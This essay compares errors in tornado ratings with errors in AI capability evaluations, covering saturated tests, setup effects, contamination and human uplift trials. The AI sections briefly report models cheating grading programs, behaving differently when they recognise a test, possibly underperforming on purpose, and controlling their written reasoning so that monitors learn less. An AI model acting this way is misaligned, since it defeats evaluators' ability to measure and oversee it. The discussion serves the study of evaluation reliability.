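From 1995 to 2006, crews drove Doppler On Wheels radars close to tornadoes on the Great Plains. A Doppler radar measures how fast rain and debris move toward or away from it, but not across its beam. Wurman and colleagues therefore added part of the tornado's forward speed when it was crossing the beam, and made a small correction for features too narrow for the beam to resolve. In a tornado that crossed rural Nebraska on 22 May 2004, the radar measured 72 m/s about 40 metres up. The corrected peak was 82 m/s (183 mph),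 which is an EF4 wind, but the tornado was officially rated 0.

All 120 tornadoes in the study came from supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that produce the most intense tornadoes. The tornadoes' median peak wind was 57 m/s (128 mph), and the highest was 144 m/s (322 mph), slightly above the top of Fujita's F5 range.

For the 82 tornadoes that also had an official rating, the ratings averaged 1.5 categories, or about 20 m/s (45 mph), lower than the radar measurements indicated. The rating was at least one category too low for 77% of them, at least three too low for 23%, and too high for only 6%. Random disagreement between surveyors would have produced far more ratings that were too high.

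| Evidence | Tornadoes | Share at EF4 or EF5 |
|---|---|---|
| Official ratings, same states and months | All recorded | 1% |
| Official ratings, tornadoes with radar data | 82 | 7% |
| Radar, all cases | 120 | 21% |
| Radar, measured below 60 metres | 28 | 25% |

Some of the ratings were low because the Weather Service gave rural tornadoes a 0 by default when nobody surveyed them. But even among the 45 tornadoes rated 1 or higher, the ratings were too low by an average of 19 m/s, or about 1.2 categories.

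The change of scale also accounts for part of the gap. Surveyors had rated these tornadoes on the old F scale, while Wurman and colleagues sorted the radar winds using the EF scale's lower wind speed thresholds. A gust of 183 mph counts as EF4 but falls within the old F3. The comparison is still fair to anyone who uses the tornado record today, because the revision kept the old ratings and attached the new wind speeds to them.

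### How far to trust the radar

The crews targeted the most promising storms, so their sample was stronger than average. Of the tornadoes they measured, 7% had official ratings of 4 or 5, compared with 1% of all tornadoes in the same states and months. The sample therefore doesn't show that a fifth of all tornadoes can do EF4 damage. But this bias can't explain the gap between radar winds and ratings for the 82 tornadoes, because both describe the same storm in each case.

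A more serious objection is that surveyors may underrate tornadoes on the Plains because there is so little there to damage, and may rate them much more accurately in towns or in the more densely populated Southeast. Wurman and colleagues accepted that the error was probably smaller in such places, but they had no data from those areas.

Lyza, Flournoy and colleagues tested this with the Weather Service's fixed radars in *Comparison of Tornado Damage Characteristics to Low-Altitude WSR-88D Radar Observations* (2024). They used 105 tornadoes from 2011 to 2023, rated EF0 to EF4, in many parts of the country. For each one, they compared the radar estimate with nearby damage and used census housing density to gauge how many buildings the tornado could have hit. Wind speeds estimated from damage were again lower than those from radar, especially for the stronger tornadoes. Housing density made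 only a small difference, so a lack of buildings to hit can't be the main explanation.

Both studies also have to account for height, because houses stand in the lowest 10 metres or so and most of the truck radar measurements came from above 60 metres. Tornadoes seem to differ from ordinary wind, which friction slows near the ground. *Tornadoes' fastest winds howl close to the ground* (Wilke, 2023) reports that Karen Kosiba and Joshua Wurman have found that the strongest winds are often very low down. Wurman and colleagues cite evidence that the wind stays about the same or weakens slightly with height above 5 to 10 metres. If so, their measurements are about right for houses or too low, whereas in ordinary wind they would be too high.

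Height matters more for the fixed radars, which sampled winds up to 150 metres above the ground. Lyza and colleagues converted those readings to a height of 15 metres, using a typical wind profile that Kosiba and Wurman had derived from mobile radar data. The Lyza study covers new places and tornadoes, but because it uses that profile, it isn't fully independent of the earlier work. According to *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?*, a summary from the National Severe Storms Laboratory, where Lyza works, much uncertainty remains about how radar winds relate to the winds the EF scale estimates.

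The hardest objection to answer is that a truck radar can pick up gusts lasting less than a second, whereas EF speeds are three-second gusts. Such a short gust might not push over a wall, and nobody knows very well how long one has to last to do so. Wurman and colleagues concede that this could make their figures too high. They point out that 13% of the tornadoes still rated EF4 or EF5 on the radar data without any corrections. That answers doubts about the corrections but not about gust length, because the uncorrected gusts were just as short. They also list several reasons why a radar might miss the peak wind, such as the time between scans and interference from objects on the ground.

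When a tornado hit Greenfield, Iowa, in May 2024, radar data implied winds above 300 mph near the ground, but surveyors found only EF4 damage. The tornado was moving at about 45 mph and spent less than a minute in the town. Wurman and Kosiba have suggested that its forward speed limited the damage, and that buildings may have disrupted the wind near the ground. If they are right, the peak wind is somewhat different from the wind that determines how badly a house is damaged, so the gap between the radar data and the rating isn't entirely the surveyors' error.

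Together, these studies are strong evidence that ratings of strong tornadoes are too low, but weaker evidence of how much too low. Correcting ratings by the average error could still improve a map of wind hazards. It would do little to improve the rating of a single tornado, because individual errors ranged from slight overrating to underrating by four categories.

### Nothing to hit

A tornado that crosses only fields may leave no damage that a surveyor can rate. The old practice was to rate such tornadoes 0, which treated missing evidence as evidence of weakness. The Weather Service now has a separate rating, EFU, for "unknown". Offices began using it in 2016 and had given it to 111 tornadoes by the end of 2018.

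A very strong tornado can also get a misleadingly low rating if it hits too little to show its strength. On 31 May 2013, the widest tornado on record, about 2.6 miles across, passed near El Reno, Oklahoma. Mobile radar measured winds of around 300 mph, and the Weather Service at first rated the tornado EF5. Later that year the agency cut the rating to EF3 because the damage its surveyors found didn't support a higher one.

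Before 2013, offices sometimes took radar winds into account, but Weather Service guidance now explicitly forbids using mobile radar data in a final rating. Excluding radar data meant discarding the better evidence for El Reno, but it avoids a regional bias. Research radars reach only a few tornadoes, mostly on the Plains, so rating those by radar and the rest by damage would make Plains tornadoes look stronger by comparison than they are.

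In *Going Back to the Original Fujita Scale* (Mike Smith Enterprises Blog, August 2013), the meteorologist Mike Smith proposed restoring Fujita's wind speeds and giving a tornado two ratings when its winds had been measured. A tornado at Rozel, Kansas, would be F4 by measured wind and F2 by damage. Researchers who wanted a consistent record could search the damage ratings alone, and building designers could use the measured winds.

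### Nothing left to destroy

In towns, surveyors usually have plenty of buildings to inspect, but they can't tell from a destroyed building whether the wind was much stronger than needed to destroy it. According to the Storm Prediction Center, engineers estimated that many homes could withstand winds of only about 100 mph, which raised the question of how a home's remains could show that the wind had exceeded 200 mph.

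If the strongest house in a town is completely destroyed at 170 mph, winds of 180, 220 and 260 mph would all leave the same empty foundation. A surveyor who records 170 mph each time will underestimate the wind speed by 10, 50 and 90 mph. Such a ceiling would widen the gap between damage-based and radar-based wind speeds as tornadoes get stronger, which is what Lyza and colleagues found. It would also affect built-up areas as well as open country, which fits their finding on housing density.

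Only 12 of the EF scale's 28 indicators have an upper-bound wind speed in the EF5 range, according to *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* (Lyza, Brooks and Krocak, 2025), an article in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. A surveyor who follows the standard bounds can't assign EF5 using the other 16, however complete the destruction. Only four of the 12, all large buildings, have an expected wind speed in the EF5 range.

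In 2014 a tornado in Vilonia, Arkansas, swept away many homes, nearly all of them without anchor bolts, and was rated EF4. Marshall, the engineer on the EF elicitation panel, called that rating a lower bound and said that EF5 winds could have occurred. Someone who reads only the official category will miss this qualification.

### Twelve years without an EF5

Before Enderlin, the last EF5 tornado had struck Moore, Oklahoma, on 20 May 2013. The gap of just over twelve years was the longest in the record. Lyza and colleagues calculated how unlikely it was. At least one tornado received a 5 in 59 of the 134 years from 1880 to 2013, or 44%. If the years are independent, the chance of ten in a row without one is

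(1 − 0.44)¹⁰ = 0.56¹⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

The 0.3% figure makes the gap look a little stranger than it was, because it is the chance for one particular decade and people calculated it after noticing the gap. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one run of ten empty years between 1880 and 2023 is about 17%. We therefore can't rule out chance alone from these probabilities, and changes in the ratings are better evidence.

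The old scale rated a tornado F5 if it swept a well-built house off its foundation, but the new scale puts the same damage, after rounding, only at the very top of EF4. NSSL's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?* calls this difference the likely fundamental cause of the gap in EF5 ratings.

It can't be the whole cause, since nine tornadoes received an EF5 rating between 2007 and 2013 under the same scale. Surveyors in those years were more willing to consider evidence besides how each house was anchored. In Parkersburg, Iowa, in 2008, they also considered how finely the wind had shredded the debris and how it had scoured the ground. In Hackleburg, Alabama, in 2011, they considered vehicles that had flown 150 to 200 yards. The Hackleburg tornado swept away dozens of homes, but surveyors explicitly recorded only one as anchored to its foundation.

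Researchers assessing damage from the 2013 Moore tornado used a detailed checklist that covered the spacing of the anchor bolts, whether the bolts had proper nuts and washers, and how far they had bent. A badly bent bolt suggests that the walls stayed attached for a while and that it took a strong wind to move them. The researchers found nine homes with EF5 damage. Lyza and colleagues think that surveyors have since applied the scale more strictly, and that this explains the later gap in EF5 ratings better than a decline in tornado strength does.

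### Parking stops, an oil rig and rail cars

Surveyors have sometimes reached a high rating through objects that the scale doesn't cover, or through damage beyond the worst state it lists.

| Tornado | Rating | Unusual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valley Mills, Texas, 1973 | F5 | Report of a pickup truck thrown about half a mile |
| Plainfield, Illinois, 1990 | F5 | Damage to a field of corn |
| Bowdle, South Dakota, 2010 | EF4 | Transmission tower thrown several hundred metres |
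| Joplin, Missouri, 2011 | EF5 | Parking stops torn out of the pavement |
| El Reno, Oklahoma, 2011 | EF5 | Damage to an oil rig, plus mobile radar data |
| Enderlin, North Dakota, 2025 | EF5 | Derailed and thrown rail cars |

Fujita himself assigned the Plainfield rating. The corn there was in much worse shape than corn next to buildings with F4 damage, so he reasoned that the wind must have been stronger. This is a sensible way to calibrate a new indicator, much like comparing two types of building in the same town after an earthquake.

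At Joplin, surveyors first identified 22 homes with EF5 damage. A team from the American Society of Civil Engineers then examined the homes and concluded that none of the damage required EF5 winds. Other researchers defended the rating because the tornado had moved concrete parking stops that weighed over 300 pounds and were fixed to the ground with steel bars. The rating stayed at EF5, although no standard indicator supported it.

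The tornado that struck near El Reno on 24 May 2011 also had no standard EF5 damage. The Weather Service rated it EF5 based on a damaged drilling rig and radar. Two years later, the agency lowered the second El Reno tornado's rating to EF3 despite radar winds of around 300 mph. The difference between those ratings reflects what the agency accepted as evidence as much as it reflects the tornadoes themselves.

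The Enderlin rating partly returned to the earlier approach, relying on calculations from the rail cars instead of on radar. Rail cars are more useful than houses for estimating the strongest winds, because a stronger wind can throw a car farther but can't do more damage to a house that is already gone. The 2024 study led by Connell Miller also estimated high wind speeds from thrown objects, roughly 250 to 280 mph in three Canadian tornadoes rated EF3 or EF4. This supports the radar studies because the method doesn't have radar's problems with height, although it depends on assumptions about how the wind lifted each object.

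Such analysis takes time. Olson notes in *The End of the EF5 Drought* that the Moore tornado received its final rating a day after it struck, while the Enderlin tornado didn't receive its own until October. If engineers can spend months on only a few famous storms, those storms will have a better chance of reaching EF5 than equally strong ones studied less closely. Clear rules for unusual evidence would reduce this problem. Current guidance calls for surveyors to consider such evidence but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

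### What a lower threshold would do

Lyza and colleagues also asked how the record would look if surveyors had kept rating the damage a 5 when a well-built house was swept away. They found 15 EF4 tornadoes with estimated winds of 190 to 200 mph, which they called "EF5 candidates". The range starts at 190 mph to include cases where surveyors had slightly reduced the standard 200 mph estimate. If the EF5 category had started at 190 mph, 44.4% of years from 1880 to 2023 would have had at least one top-rated tornado, almost the same as the 44.0% before the gap.

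The match is less exact if we count tornadoes instead of years. From 1973 to January 2007, 28 of the 17,375 tornadoes rated F1 or higher (0.16%) were F5s. From then until the end of 2022, the share was 0.10%. Adding the candidates raises it to 0.27%, but most of the excess over the old rate comes from one exceptional outbreak in April 2011. Without that outbreak, the share is 0.17%.

A threshold of 190 mph would therefore make the ratings fairly consistent with the old ones, but not necessarily accurate. The old ratings weren't based on measured winds, and Lyza and colleagues warn that EF speeds probably underestimate the winds in strong tornadoes.

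### How the whole record shifted

EF5 tornadoes are too rare to support good statistics. *Changes in Tornado Climatology Accompanying the Enhanced Fujita Scale* (Edwards, Brooks and Cohn, 2021) examined 29,336 tornadoes of every strength, half from the last twelve years of the F scale and half from the first twelve years of the EF scale. When the EF scale replaced the F scale in 2007, ratings on the two scales were meant to be interchangeable.

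Ratings rose at the bottom of the scale, where the share of tornadoes rated 0 fell from 64% to 55% and the share rated 1 rose from 26% to 33%. Higher on the scale, they later fell. From 1975 to 1995, about a quarter of the tornadoes that reached one category also reached the next, averaged over categories 1 to 3. That share increased for a few years after the EF scale was introduced, then fell steeply from 2013, to nearly 10% in 2018. From 2016 to 2018, only 5 of 3,493 tornadoes were rated 4 or 5.

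The timing supports the view that surveyors became stricter after 2013, since the effect of a change in the scale alone should have appeared in 2007. But Edwards and colleagues couldn't establish a cause. Around the same time, the Weather Service was also upgrading its radars to detect flying debris, which helped surveyors find damage. Most entries in the record have too little detail about how the surveyor reached a rating to separate these effects.

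The clearest jump was in recorded path width, which the scale wasn't supposed to affect. The average rose from 89 to 151 metres, mostly as soon as the EF scale came into use. Edwards and colleagues know of no change in the atmosphere that could have widened tornadoes so suddenly. Surveyors had more kinds of damage to look for, and later had better mapping tools, so they may have found more of each path. The new widths could be more accurate. Wurman and colleagues used radar to measure a median diameter of about 450 metres, while official widths were under 100 metres, although the two definitions of width differ.

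These shifts can mislead people who use the record for other purposes. Researchers built an index of tornado energy from path area and ratings, and its median roughly tripled between the two periods. Someone looking for an effect of climate change could easily mistake a change in survey methods for stronger tornadoes.

Death tolls also suggest that the upper categories have changed. According to *On the Consistency between the Fujita and Enhanced Fujita Scales*, the average EF4 tornado of 2014 to 2023 was more than 2.5 times as deadly as the average F4 of 1977 to 2006. We would expect this if storms once rated F5 were now rated EF4, and weaker storms once rated F4 were now rated EF3. But deaths also depend on how many people live in the path, what they live in and how much warning they get, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

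### How both complaints can be right

Engineers pressed for the EF scale because they thought Fujita's wind speeds were too high, and radar researchers now complain that ratings are too low. Both groups can be right, because the engineers were criticizing the wind speeds Fujita assigned to each rating, while the radar researchers are criticizing the ratings that tornadoes receive.

The engineers were estimating the wind needed to cause a given amount of damage, while the radar researchers are trying to find the tornado's peak wind. The peak can be much higher, either because the strongest wind missed every building or because it was far stronger than the damage required. If it takes a wind of at least w to destroy a house, and the tornado's peak wind is W, a destroyed house shows only that W ≥ w. The engineers can therefore be right that w is lower than Fujita thought without knowing anything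 new about W.

Suppose a tornado with a peak wind of 250 mph destroys a house that would have failed at 170 mph. The minimum wind speed for an F5 rating on Fujita's scale, 262 mph as a three-second gust, is 92 mph above the speed needed to destroy the house but only 12 mph above the tornado's peak. An engineer's correct estimate of 170 mph for the house is 80 mph below the peak.

The F scale had two errors that partly cancelled out, and the revision corrected only one. In the journal version of *Comparison of Tornado Damage Characteristics*, Lyza and colleagues suggest that Fujita's old speeds may be better estimates of the peak wind in strong tornadoes. That doesn't show that his curve was good engineering, because in a tornado that did peak at 170 mph, the same F5 rating would overstate the wind by 92 mph. Phan and Simiu's argument about the houses in Jarrell also still holds.

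Returning to the old speeds would therefore bring the average rating closer to radar measurements but make some individual ratings much worse. A better correction would keep the engineers' estimate for the house as a minimum, then use radar, thrown objects or other evidence to estimate how much stronger the wind was.

### What should an EF5 mean?

Lyza and colleagues end their 2025 article by asking what the top rating should represent. It could represent a wind speed, which engineers need to design buildings. Wurman and colleagues think that hazard maps and perhaps building standards should allow for stronger tornadoes. But if EF5 meant a peak wind above 200 mph, many more tornadoes would qualify. Wurman and Kosiba (2025), in *Radar Determined Intense Tornado Frequencies, Wind Profiles and the BEST Tornado Study*, count more than 30 tornadoes since 1995 with calculated winds that strong.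 Most did not receive an EF5 rating, and the radar trucks have sampled only a small share of the country's tornadoes.

Another answer is to keep the top rating about as rare as it used to be. In the later F-scale years, between 0.1% and 0.2% of tornadoes rated F1 or higher were F5s, and forecasters and the public came to expect a 5 to be that exceptional. Moving the threshold to 190 mph would roughly preserve this meaning. But this approach assumes that the true frequency of the strongest tornadoes has stayed about the same, so a threshold chosen to reproduce the old frequency can't serve as evidence that tornadoes haven't changed.

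The most radical option Lyza and colleagues raise is to rate a tornado's total impact, with wind as only one part. This would suit people who want to know how bad a disaster was. The Joplin tornado, which devastated a city, would belong at the top whatever engineers concluded about its wind speed from the parking stops. But a violent tornado over farmland would rate low even if its winds were measured perfectly, so the rating would be of little use to engineers who want to know about wind.

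One number can't serve all these purposes well. Smith's proposal for separate measured and damage-based ratings seems the best starting point, and agencies could record deaths and losses beside them, as the American tornado database already does. Most tornadoes would still have no measured wind speed, so their damage ratings would remain the only evidence of their strength. Agencies could easily improve the ratings based on a destroyed building by adding "at least" before the wind speed.

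## Systematic errors in evidence about AI capability

When an AI model passes nearly every task in a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its capability, just as a destroyed house gives only a lower bound on wind speed. Damage surveys mostly underrate strong tornadoes, but errors in AI testing can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is. Even someone who knew about every error might therefore not know whether the final estimate was too high or too low.

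AI developers would therefore benefit even more than meteorologists from occasional direct measurements, the subject of the fifth premise in the argument for AI tiers. Unlike tornadoes, AI companies and their models can also adapt to the rating, so the sixth premise, that the thing rated doesn't adapt, may not hold.

### Tests that models have outgrown

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to set a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its evidence included past trends, some information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make, such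 as choosing poor measures of success.

Easy tests barely distinguish between strong models, as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows. On a test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 0 scores 50% and a model with an ability of 1 scores 73%. Models with abilities of 5 and 6 score 99.3% and 99.8%. Both pairs differ by one unit of ability, but on a 100-question test the stronger two would differ by less than half a question on average.

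METR's time horizons had this problem by March 2026. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best models passed almost all of the tasks. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate and the lower bound is less than half of it, so the test was much better at ruling out low values than high ones. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

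Tests of dangerous capabilities have also become too easy for recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company no longer runs several automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have beaten the highest human scores. This is part of the reason the company is less confident than before in its low estimate of the risk from automated research.

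Anthropic also tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range for the second of Anthropic's tiers for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. Those objections are fair, but if a company discounts a test whenever a model does well on it, the test can only support the lower tier.

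Anyone who takes a saturated score at face value will underestimate the model. They may also underestimate progress because, as Lewis notes in *General capability*, scores must level off near 100% even if the models keep improving.

Evaluators can sometimes keep an old test useful for longer by scoring it differently, though eventually they will need a harder one. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models study measurements of RNA sequences, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones. Anthropic at first reported only how well a model ranked all the sequences and the score of its best design. It found that recent models differed more clearly in how well they ranked the top 5% of sequences and in how good their typical design was, so it now reports those as well.

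### The setup changes the score

A score measures a model together with its instructions, tools and computing time. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's organisers, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's online analysis of that model's launch, compares OpenAI's figure of 99.9% with an outside measurement of 63%.

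Which score to use depends on the danger being assessed. A well-funded group of hackers would build its own tools, so the higher score is probably a better guide to what it could do with the model. A novice typing questions into a chatbot would be using something closer to the standard setup. The wording of OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra reflects this, since it describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

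Extra attempts can matter as much as better tools. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

In practice, a model may keep failing for the same reason, so the true figure could be much lower. But an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one, while an evaluator who uses the average success rate would report 5%.

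Anthropic measured how more time and information affected models' results on the RNA test. Models normally got two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In a second version they got 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version.

The test setup can change which model scores higher. Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology, so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't think these changes reflect real differences in ability, and it is probably right. Both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.221, so their order didn't matter here. Near a threshold, a reversal like this could put the wrong model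 in the higher tier.

Refusals can also lower scores, as they did for Astra. To limit refusals, Anthropic did much of its biology testing on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards. That version still sometimes refused or did worse than it could have. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses its experts found, such as overoptimistic plans, were worse in that version than in the released model.

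Most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is, because evaluators rarely find the best setup. A score can also be too high if the evaluator's tools have already done the hardest part of the task. The score then partly measures the evaluator's work, and a user without those tools would get less from the model.

### Abilities nobody has tested

AI tiers generally have no equivalent of the "unknown" rating for tornadoes, so a model with no test results for some ability can look the same as a model that lacks that ability.

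Anthropic accepts that its biology tests have gaps. They use limited tasks designed to draw out particular skills, so they may miss the risk from general improvements that make all biological research more productive. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The automatic grading accepts some designs that wouldn't work and rejects some approaches that might, so Anthropic doubts that the results are good evidence of real success. Dropping a bad test is sensible, but unless something replaces it, the record will contain no evidence on that ability.

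A missing test usually leads people to underestimate a danger, but it can also lead them to overestimate a model's general ability. METR's original time horizon tasks were mostly software tasks whose results were easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a broader set of results. The additions included tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who had seen only the software results would have expected too much of models on these tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

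### Scores that are too high

Test answers can leak into a model's training data. To guard against this, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench from newer flaws. Astra scored 39% on the rebuilt version, compared with 100% on the original, according to noze.

The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the 61-point drop doesn't measure memorisation. Astra also couldn't have remembered the two previously unknown flaws it found along the way. But someone who had only the first score couldn't have told skill from recall. Anthropic avoids this problem on its RNA test and on a related test about virus shells by using unpublished sequences.

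Models can also pass tasks by cheating, for example by satisfying the grading program without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many such cases. If evaluators count these cases as passes, they will overestimate the model's ability.

The tasks may also be easier or tidier than real work. The Remote Labor Index tries to avoid this by giving AI agents real, paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The same model wrote a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Few people who knew only about the proof would guess that the model falls short of a professional's standard on most freelance jobs. The gap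 is closing quickly, though. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, it is doubtful that a model's exam score shows how much the model would help a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

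Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, and the virus they used was harmless. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

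Evidence that was easier to gather had suggested the opposite. The models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology. In a companion study, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would succeed. Both predictions were too high, as was the predicted difference between the groups. This comparison is a rare check on expert elicitation, the method used to set the EF scale's wind speeds.

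*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate trial done entirely on computers, compared novices with and without access to language models on biology questions and coding problems.

| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy on questions and coding problems | Share who completed the core laboratory tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
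| Internet and AI models | Over 17% | 5.2% |

The computer-based trial reports a 4.16-fold gain, but this is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a slightly smaller factor. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without. Experts averaged 22.1% in Anthropic's system card, so judged by scores alone, the novices with models had become better than virologists.

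Hong and colleagues suggest why this doesn't carry over to the laboratory. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models may still have helped in the trial. People who had them got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, it makes a fourfold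 improvement in lab work look unlikely for those models.

### Developers that adapt

Developers can improve test scores without training on the test. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and evaluators prefer those tasks too. Developers therefore tend to improve their models fastest at the work that is easiest to test. A rater who treats those tests as a sample of everything the model can do will overestimate the model, as results on METR's judgement tasks suggest.

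Developers have the opposite incentive when they assign a tier, because a higher tier means more expensive safeguards and may limit what they can sell. This incentive is most likely to matter when the evidence is close to a threshold, as it was for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet its research threshold, which a doubling would have met, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

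An estimate of 1.9 is below 2, so the decision was defensible. But a company that assigned the highest tier it couldn't rule out would have decided the other way, and Anthropic uses that kind of precaution for known biological weapons. If a company can choose between the two rules after seeing the evidence, its ratings will tend toward the tier it prefers. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra shows that companies don't always choose the less demanding tier.

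Outside evaluators are a partial check because they depend on the company for access. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. An error in the company's own testing could easily pass into the outside assessment, though these limits don't mean that the information was wrong.

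### Models that recognise tests

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

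These audits examine how a model behaves, not what it can do, so they don't show that its capability scores are wrong. Those scores could be wrong if a model deliberately did badly, which would make it look safer than it is. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after reviewing the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic's monitoring found no cases in Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning. As models get better at this, a review of their reasoning becomes weaker evidence that they are trying their best.

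### What could serve as AI's radar

Radar exposed the errors in tornado ratings because it measured the same storms without relying on damage. An AI equivalent would have to measure real help or harm without sharing the faults of ordinary tests. Controlled trials with people, costly realistic tests and later use in the field could each do part of this.

Controlled trials come closest for biological weapons, but they need a lot of people when success is rare. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from p₁ = 6.6% to p₂ = 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

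(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 317 people,

or four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers can get more from a small trial by recording how far each person got, much as surveyors record degrees of damage instead of only whether a house is standing. They then have to assume that getting further brings people closer to finishing.

Trials also go out of date. Most of the models in the Boston laboratory trial came from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones, so the result shouldn't reassure anyone about Astra or Mythos 5.2. It will stay useful for longer as evidence of how far an exam can mislead, though one trial supports a correction much less well than the 82 tornadoes in the radar study.

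Realistic tests are quicker. In one of Karnofsky's examples of a hardest feasible test, a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Running such a test occasionally could show whether simpler tests had predicted its result, much as radar measurements of wind speed can check tornado ratings based on damage.

Anthropic ran a trial for its novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, which depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

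This suggests that Mythos 5.1 can make up for much of a specialist's knowledge, though with five teams, luck could account for much of the result. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, mainly because its expert testers found that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made errors that only an expert would catch. Here the realistic exercise looked more worrying than some of the other evidence, unlike the Boston trial, which looked less worrying than the exams.

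The exercise also had no teams working without the model. Anthropic instead asked participants whether they could have completed the task without it, and seven of nine thought they couldn't have. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have done the task in the 16 hours without the model, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. Such guesses are weak evidence. In the Boston trial, participants without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

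No plan in the Mythos 5.2 exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have triggered the higher tier. By contrast, a radar measurement was useful for checking tornado ratings because each category already had a wind speed attached.

Field use is the best evidence of a model's capability when its users are the people it is meant to help. Anthropic's researchers use a new model for weeks before release, and the company gives their experience more weight than any test when judging whether the model could replace them. Nobody can responsibly wait for field use to show whether a model could help someone make weapons. Incidents come too late, and they depend on too much besides the model.

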